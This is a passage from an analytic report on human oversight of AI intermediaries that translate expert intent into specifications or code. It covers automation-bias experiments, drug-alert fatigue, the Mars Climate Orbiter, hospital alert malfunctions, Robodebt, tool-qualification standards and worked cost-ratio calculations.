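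That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a single session produced 11 of the 65 wrong answers in the AI group. The grading also relied on BIRD, whose reference queries contain many errors. Still, the study shows no sign that checking made up for the system's mistakes. People who wrote SQL by hand got 36% of the queries wrong by this measure, which gives a rough error rate for one kind of fallback.

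People are less likely to notice an error when the result looks ordinary. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation and randomised whether a simple mistake would produce an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected.

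Recent models may change how much people check. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan and Cao (2026) watched 16 people repair queries with models that were good at the task. The participants trusted the models but varied widely in how much work they gave them. Some deliberately withheld context to keep the model in a limited role, such as a sounding board. An intermediary therefore can't assume that a gap in a request is an oversight, or that the user has shared everything they know.

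### Practising experts

Most of the people who read formulas and judged tests were students or researchers. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder's 15 participants as professional developers, but nine of them worked in academia. In a group that small, the gap between 84% and 64% amounts to three people.

A practising physician might catch a rule that makes no clinical sense and that a logic student would miss, but the physician is busier and would see mostly correct rules. At least half of the translations in these experiments were wrong, so participants had good reason to look for errors. If only one rule in 50 is wrong, a reviewer may stop looking carefully. A hospital could test for this by adding a few rules with known errors to a reviewer's ordinary work before any of the rules are used.

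Studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, have included more practising experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

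Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting GPT-4o's advice. Physicians whose advice had no planted errors chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases. The second figure includes the three cases with advice without planted errors, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

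Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. In all four, experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used crowd workers, who had little reason to check carefully. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found that physicians wrote similar notes whether or not they had received a chatbot's assessment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught.

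The design of the approval screen also affects whether experts catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If approving a rule takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will probably approve rules they should reject.

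### When the system withholds its answer

The usual calculation assumes that people do as well after a system abstains as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read about patients with severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They handled the first three patients without AI help. For the next six, half the clinicians saw all of an AI system's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other half, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

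The table covers only the decisions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but didn't reduce the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The system still showed its other predictions, which may have drawn attention to those conditions instead.

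Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, so practice may help. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and the patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this fall was not statistically significant.

An intermediary could have a similar effect. If it hands a colleague an alert rule with the cutoff filled in and the time window left blank, the colleague may concentrate on the blank and accept a wrong cutoff. A deployer should therefore measure the colleague's error rate on requests the system has handed over, not on work from before the system was introduced.

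### Too many interruptions

Hospital prescribing systems have long warned clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, and clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%. At a Belgian hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions.

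Overriding a warning can be correct, because many warnings don't apply to the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covered 23 studies, in which reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five studies looked at what happened to patients.

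Some evidence suggests that people respond less as interruptions accumulate. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites earlier research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* also found that each additional alert made an override more likely. But its alerts reappeared when a patient renewed a prescription, and a clinician who knows that the patient tolerates the drug has good reason to dismiss the repeat. Some of these overrides may therefore reflect good judgement rather than fatigue.

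A question from an intermediary differs from a warning because the physician has just asked for something and can't get it without answering. The physician can still answer carelessly, especially if most earlier questions were pointless. The potassium alert will also add to the warnings staff receive. If a faulty version raises false alarms, staff may start to ignore correct warnings, including those from other alerts.

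### A fallback that gets worse with use

The theory section's rule, under which the intermediary should return its translation if p < q + h/C, treats the colleague's error rate q as fixed. If the colleague gets less careful as handovers accumulate, each new handover also makes the others slightly more dangerous. With n handovers, and an error rate that rises by s with each one, the limit becomes

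p < q + ns + h/C.

The table uses invented figures. An error costs 1,000 (C) and a handover costs 5 (h). The colleague's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points for each handover per 100 requests.

| Handovers per 100 requests | Colleague's error rate | Limit if the rate were fixed | Limit with the effect on other handovers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
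| 40 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 60 | 4.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

At 40 handovers, the intermediary should return a translation with a 5% chance of error, even though the colleague would get that request wrong only 3% of the time, because handing it over would take attention away from the other 40. The higher limit doesn't make the returned translation any safer, and a hospital in this position would probably do better to add reviewers or decline some requests. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly reviewers of translations get worse as handovers increase, so a deployer can't yet reliably estimate s.

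The chance that an expert misses an error matters even more when the intermediary proceeds on a stated assumption. In the earlier potassium example, the physician missed 20% of wrong assumptions, and the average loss from proceeding was 61.2. If the physician missed 55%, the share of wrong programs that the crowd workers accepted, that loss would rise to about 166. The loss from asking the question first would still be 5.

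## Accident reports and safety standards: how unequal the costs are

The harm figures in the potassium examples are invented, but accident investigations and case reports describe real losses. In the best-documented cases, people rather than AI translated expert intent into specifications or code.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on September 23, 1999, as it entered orbit. On the way, the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a written specification required the results in newton-seconds, the metric unit. The software gave them in pound-seconds, so the navigators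 underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

The same files also had obvious faults. For four months they were in the wrong format and the navigators couldn't use them. Engineers fixed the format by April 1999, and within a week the navigators noticed that the numbers looked wrong, but they didn't find the cause until September 29, six days after the loss. They couldn't measure the thrusters' effect directly because the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth. The team also discussed the discrepancy by email instead of entering it in the formal problem-tracking system.

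NASA had planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres, but later calculations put it at 57 kilometres. The orbiter needed at least 80 kilometres to survive. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* (Lloyd, 1999) gives the cost of the spacecraft as $125 million.

A check would have taken little effort. The spacecraft calculated the pushes in the right units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison of those results with the tracking data might have exposed the error. Asking which units to use would have added nothing, because the specification already stated them. The request was clear but had been mistranslated, so the output needed checking.

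### Hospital alerts that fail to fire

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital software, most of them in alert rules. In each case, the software mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. For example, several organisations had alerts that suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients who weren't taking one. Their lists of beta-blockers included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma and don't replace a heart drug. The software therefore gave no alert for heart patients who used the drops.

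The table shows four of the other cases.

| When the alert should fire | What the rule did | How somebody found the error |
|---|---|---|
| A smoker takes no drug to help them quit | Stayed silent if the patient used a nasal spray for dry eyes that contains such a drug | One of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray |
| A patient would receive two blood thinners | Stayed silent if one was a tablet and the other an injection | Not stated |
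| A transplant patient on cyclosporine needs blood tests | Also fired for cyclosporine eye drops | Clinicians complained in their comments |
| A patient with a long-acting anaesthetic would receive another | Also fired for anaesthetics applied to the skin | Clinicians complained in their comments |

Clinicians report false alarms because they are annoying, but they can't report an alert they never see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) likewise found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that failures to fire are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time. The smoking alert was wrong for less than two years, because US regulators approved the nasal spray in 2021 and the paper that reported the error appeared in August 2022. That paper gives no durations for the other cases.

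It also reports no injured patients but warns that the beta-blocker error could lead to undertreatment. The actual harm is unknown because it is hard to trace a heart attack to an alert that didn't appear.

Asking a clinician whether eye drops count as a beta-blocker would have taken seconds. A fixed rule about eye drops, tablets and injections is a poor substitute for asking, because the right answer depends on the drug. Ignoring a duplicate is usually safe when a patient uses an antifungal shampoo and takes the same drug by mouth, but dangerous when the patient is on two blood thinners.

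The rule behind the smoking error was right when it was written, so no question about the drugs then on the market would have exposed the error. The hospital's drug database added the spray to the list automatically, years after regulators approved the original tablet. An intermediary that checks its work only when it writes a rule can't catch this kind of error. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend an automatic notice whenever a known drug appears in a new form.

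Many malfunctions have such later causes. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports that in the 2016 study's survey of hospital information officers, 62% blamed a software upgrade, 62% a change in codes or data fields, and 41% a rule that someone had accidentally switched on or off. Only 7% had never seen a malfunction. Translation errors also occur. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) covers 68 cases from 14 American sites and lists the difficulty of designing and building a rule correctly among the recurring problems.

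### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the scheme divided the recorded income equally among the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other half. They correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so a program that runs normally and does the arithmetic correctly still makes them seem to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed.

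People noticed this error early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still continued to raise debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. Tribunals had also rejected the method in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

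*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that a court ruled it unlawful in 2019 and that the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the loss, but neither fully accounts for the distress of people who received demands for money they didn't owe.

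Asking a lawyer whether the law allowed averaging would have cost very little. But the royal commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about this, so another question might have changed nothing. Officials had chosen averaging, and the program may well have done what they wanted. The error was that their instructions didn't match the law. An intermediary that asks only the person making a request can't catch this kind of error if that person is content with it.

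The scheme asked the people it accused to explain the difference between their reports and the tax records, and if they didn't reply, it used the average. Some couldn't reply because of disability or distress. An intermediary also needs a rule for unanswered questions. If it returns its best guess after a day without a reply, a physician on holiday has in effect approved the guess.

### Estimating a cost ratio from disasters

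Suppose that comparing the orbiter's two sets of figures would have taken $20,000 of engineers' time. The spacecraft cost 6,250 times as much, but that ratio overstates the case for checking, because investigators knew in hindsight which comparison would have exposed the error. Beforehand, engineers might have had a thousand equally sensible comparisons to make, at a total cost of $20 million. Making them all would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing the spacecraft by more than 16 percentage points.

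Accident reports also make the typical error look more damaging than it is, because boards of inquiry don't investigate small errors. The next table shows an invented set of 1,000 translation errors.

| Result | Errors | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A quick correction | 990 | 1,000 | 990,000 |
| Serious rework | 9 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| A disaster | 1 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

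The average error costs about 102,000. If a question costs 50, the true cost ratio is about 2,000. Someone who read only the report on the disaster would estimate 2 million. But a deployer who looked at 100 of these errors at random would have a 90% chance of missing the disaster, and would then typically estimate about 40. Ordinary records can therefore mislead too, by making the ratio look too low. A hospital could use its own records to estimate the cost of common errors and accident reports to estimate the size of the worst loss, though it would still have to guess how likely that loss is.

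A collection of failures also cannot provide an error rate. We can infer little about a single rule even from the finding that 93% of information officers had seen a malfunction, because each hospital may run hundreds of rules. AI intermediaries may also make different mistakes from people. For example, a current model might reliably convert pounds to newtons but misread "consecutive".

### Tool confidence in cars

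Safety engineers have long used tools, such as compilers, that can put errors into a product, and they rarely know how often a tool does so. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, therefore rates a tool on two points other than its error rate.

*Tool impact* is TI1 if a fault in the tool could not lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and TI2 if it could. *Tool error detection* is rated from TD1 to TD3. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains that TD1 means high confidence that the team will prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings together determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL).

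| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team must *qualify* the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its intended use. The standard also grades each hazard from A to D by how severe, likely and controllable it is, and recommends stronger evidence for the more serious grades.

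Suppose a language model writes code that applies a car's brakes when two consecutive sensor readings show an obstacle. An error could cause a crash, so the impact is TI2. If the team only compiles the code and glances at it, detection is TD3 and the model is a TCL3 tool. If other engineers write thorough tests from the original requirement, review the code and run established analysis tools, the team may be able to argue for TD1, in which case the model needs no qualification.

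Suppose the model writes the specification instead, and takes "two consecutive readings" to mean any two readings within a second. Engineers write their tests from that specification, so code that repeats the misreading passes them all. Even thorough tests give no reason to rate detection better than TD3, because they don't check the specification against what the first engineer meant. A review by that engineer would help, but people miss many errors in specifications, so the team should measure how many the review catches.

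itemis' *Tool Qualification* gives ways to qualify a tool, including a record of successful use, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, and tests of the tool itself. The remaining method is to develop the tool under a safety standard. All four are difficult for a commercial language model. The record of use loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model, and customers can't usually inspect its development. Tests are possible, but certifying a very low error rate takes thousands of labelled translations. Most teams would probably do better to improve their checks until the model reaches TCL1. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes something similar, with AI tools throughout the development of car software and conventional checks on what they produce.

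### Tool qualification in aircraft

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C has a companion standard for tools, DO-330. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a team must qualify a tool if they intend to rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be.

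A language model that writes software whose failure could cause a crash could insert an error, so relying on its output without verification would require TQL-1. The developers would have to treat the model almost as strictly as the flight software, with documented requirements, design and tests, which seems out of reach for current models. If a person writes the code and the model only looks for errors, it can miss an error but can't insert one, so TQL-5 is enough. The level rises to TQL-4 if the team uses the model's approval to justify dropping another check.

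A model that writes specifications can do as much damage as one that writes code. If a fully qualified generator turns a specification into flight software, it will reproduce any error in the specification, so its qualification does not protect against specification errors. The specification needs a separate check against what the engineers intended.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), takes the same approach to AI tools. It told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, and that otherwise the level of qualification should match the risk. It added that just having a person in the loop isn't enough.

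Under both standards, a developer can make up for an unreliable tool with a reliable check. This is compatible with Chow's rule, because an error does far less harm on average if a later check nearly always catches it. But the standards use judgements such as "high confidence" where Chow's rule requires a number, so two teams could rate the same check differently.

### Language models as engineering tools

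Standards for AI tools are still in preparation. Slides from June 2026 by ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, describe a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) also lists an aviation standard, ED-324, planned for the end of the year. Meanwhile, researchers have tested how well automatic checks can compensate for a model's errors.

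*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write control software for a ground robot, a safety monitor and a chemical detector. Three programs then tried to prove that the software met its formal requirements. With their feedback, the model produced software that passed within two or three attempts in all 15 runs. Without it, the software passed the earlier checks but failed at least one of the three programs in all 15 runs. In eight of these runs, only one program found a fault, so leaving out that program would have let faulty software through.

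The success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the model kept revising until the same three programs accepted its work. Their acceptance doesn't show that the software would control a real robot safely. The programs check a formal model that other software extracts from the code, and nobody has yet qualified that other software under an aviation or industrial standard. The paper therefore presents the results as evidence for an engineer to review.

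Checkers have faults too. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used a checker on programs that a language model had written to control an industrial process. The checker produced invalid proofs of a safety rule for 63 programs, including the best one, because it had kept old values for code it couldn't translate. A separate fault made 22 programs appear to break rules. The researchers fixed both faults before publishing their final results.

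A proof also shows only that code meets its specification, which may be weak or even empty, as *P³* (2026) warns. Checks of coding style are even weaker evidence that code does what the user intended, since code that follows every style rule can still make a car brake at the wrong moment. *Generation and Verification* (2026) compared AI-written car software with human code on 822 functions, mainly by how well each followed coding rules.

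### False trips and missed dangers

Chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down a process when sensors detect danger, such as excessive pressure. These systems can fail through a *false trip*, which stops a healthy plant, or a *missed danger*, which lets a dangerous one keep running. Engineers control the balance between the two partly by choosing how many sensors must agree before the plant stops. For an intermediary, a false trip corresponds to a needless abstention, and a missed danger to a silent error.

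Suppose that each year a sensor has a 2% chance of sticking at "danger" and a 1% chance of becoming unable to detect a real danger, and that nobody finds a fault until the yearly inspection. Such a danger arises once every ten years on average. A false trip costs 100,000 and a missed danger costs 100 million. If sensors fail independently, the results are as follows.

| The plant shuts down if | Chance of a false trip per year | Dangers missed | Average yearly cost |
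|---|---:|---:|---:|
| its only sensor detects danger | 2.0% | 1.0% | 102,000 |
| either of two sensors does | 4.0% | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| both of two sensors do | 0.04% | 2.0% | 199,000 |
| at least two of three do | 0.12% | 0.03% | **3,100** |

Although a missed danger costs a thousand times as much as a false trip, the most cautious arrangement, shutting down on either of two signals, costs more than requiring two of three. Its extra false trips cost more than it saves by catching a few extra dangers. The table leaves out the price of the third sensor. If a missed danger cost more than about 194 million, the more cautious arrangement would cost less.

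Sensors can also fail together. If one missed detection in ten comes from a cause that affects every sensor, such as the same wrong setting, then every arrangement misses at least 0.1% of dangers, at a cost of 10,000 a year or more, and adding identical sensors doesn't prevent these shared misses. Language models can also share a misreading, so a hospital that wants a second check on a potassium rule may learn more by running the rule on past patients than by asking another model.

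IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, also sets four levels of required reliability for systems that rarely have to act. At the lowest level, a system may fail in up to one in ten emergencies, and at the highest it must fail in fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers choose the level based on how severe and likely the accident is and what other protection the plant has. A deployer could similarly require stricter checks for alert rules than for charts, even without an exact cost ratio.

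### When waiting does harm

Abstaining also harms people, though they are harder to identify. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal article about faulty hospital software, notes that rule-based advice has reduced medication errors and made diagnosis more timely. Patients lose those benefits while a hospital waits for a rule. EASA similarly observes that some AI applications in aviation improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

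In the potassium examples, a question does 5 units of harm and a rule that misses emergencies does 1,000. The figure of 5 is reasonable if the physician answers within minutes. But suppose the question has to go to a committee that meets in two weeks, and a working alert would prevent 500 units of harm a week. Waiting then does 1,000 units of harm, as much as the bad rule. The delay reduces the ratio between the two harms from 200 to about 1, and a faster way to get an answer would do more good than a better confidence score.

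A temporary rule can also reduce the harm from waiting. If the intermediary doesn't know whether "consecutive" means two in a row or two within a day, the hospital could run an alert that fires under either reading until the physician replies. It would raise more false alarms, but it wouldn't miss a patient because of that ambiguity. This works only when one error is clearly worse than the other. If a rule gives a drug automatically, acting under either reading could be the more dangerous choice.

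Some systems have no safe state to stop in. About an hour before the Mars Climate Orbiter was due to enter orbit, new calculations put its closest approach as low as 110 kilometres, about half the planned height. The team discussed an emergency correction but didn't make it. The spacecraft was already following its programmed sequence, which left no time to send and verify new commands, and nobody had completed the analysis and tests for such a correction. NASA's board recommended that the team for the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, set criteria for a late correction in advance and rehearse it. An intermediary that controls a moving vehicle needs the same preparation, because it can't rely on asking the operator if the answer will arrive after the vehicle must act.
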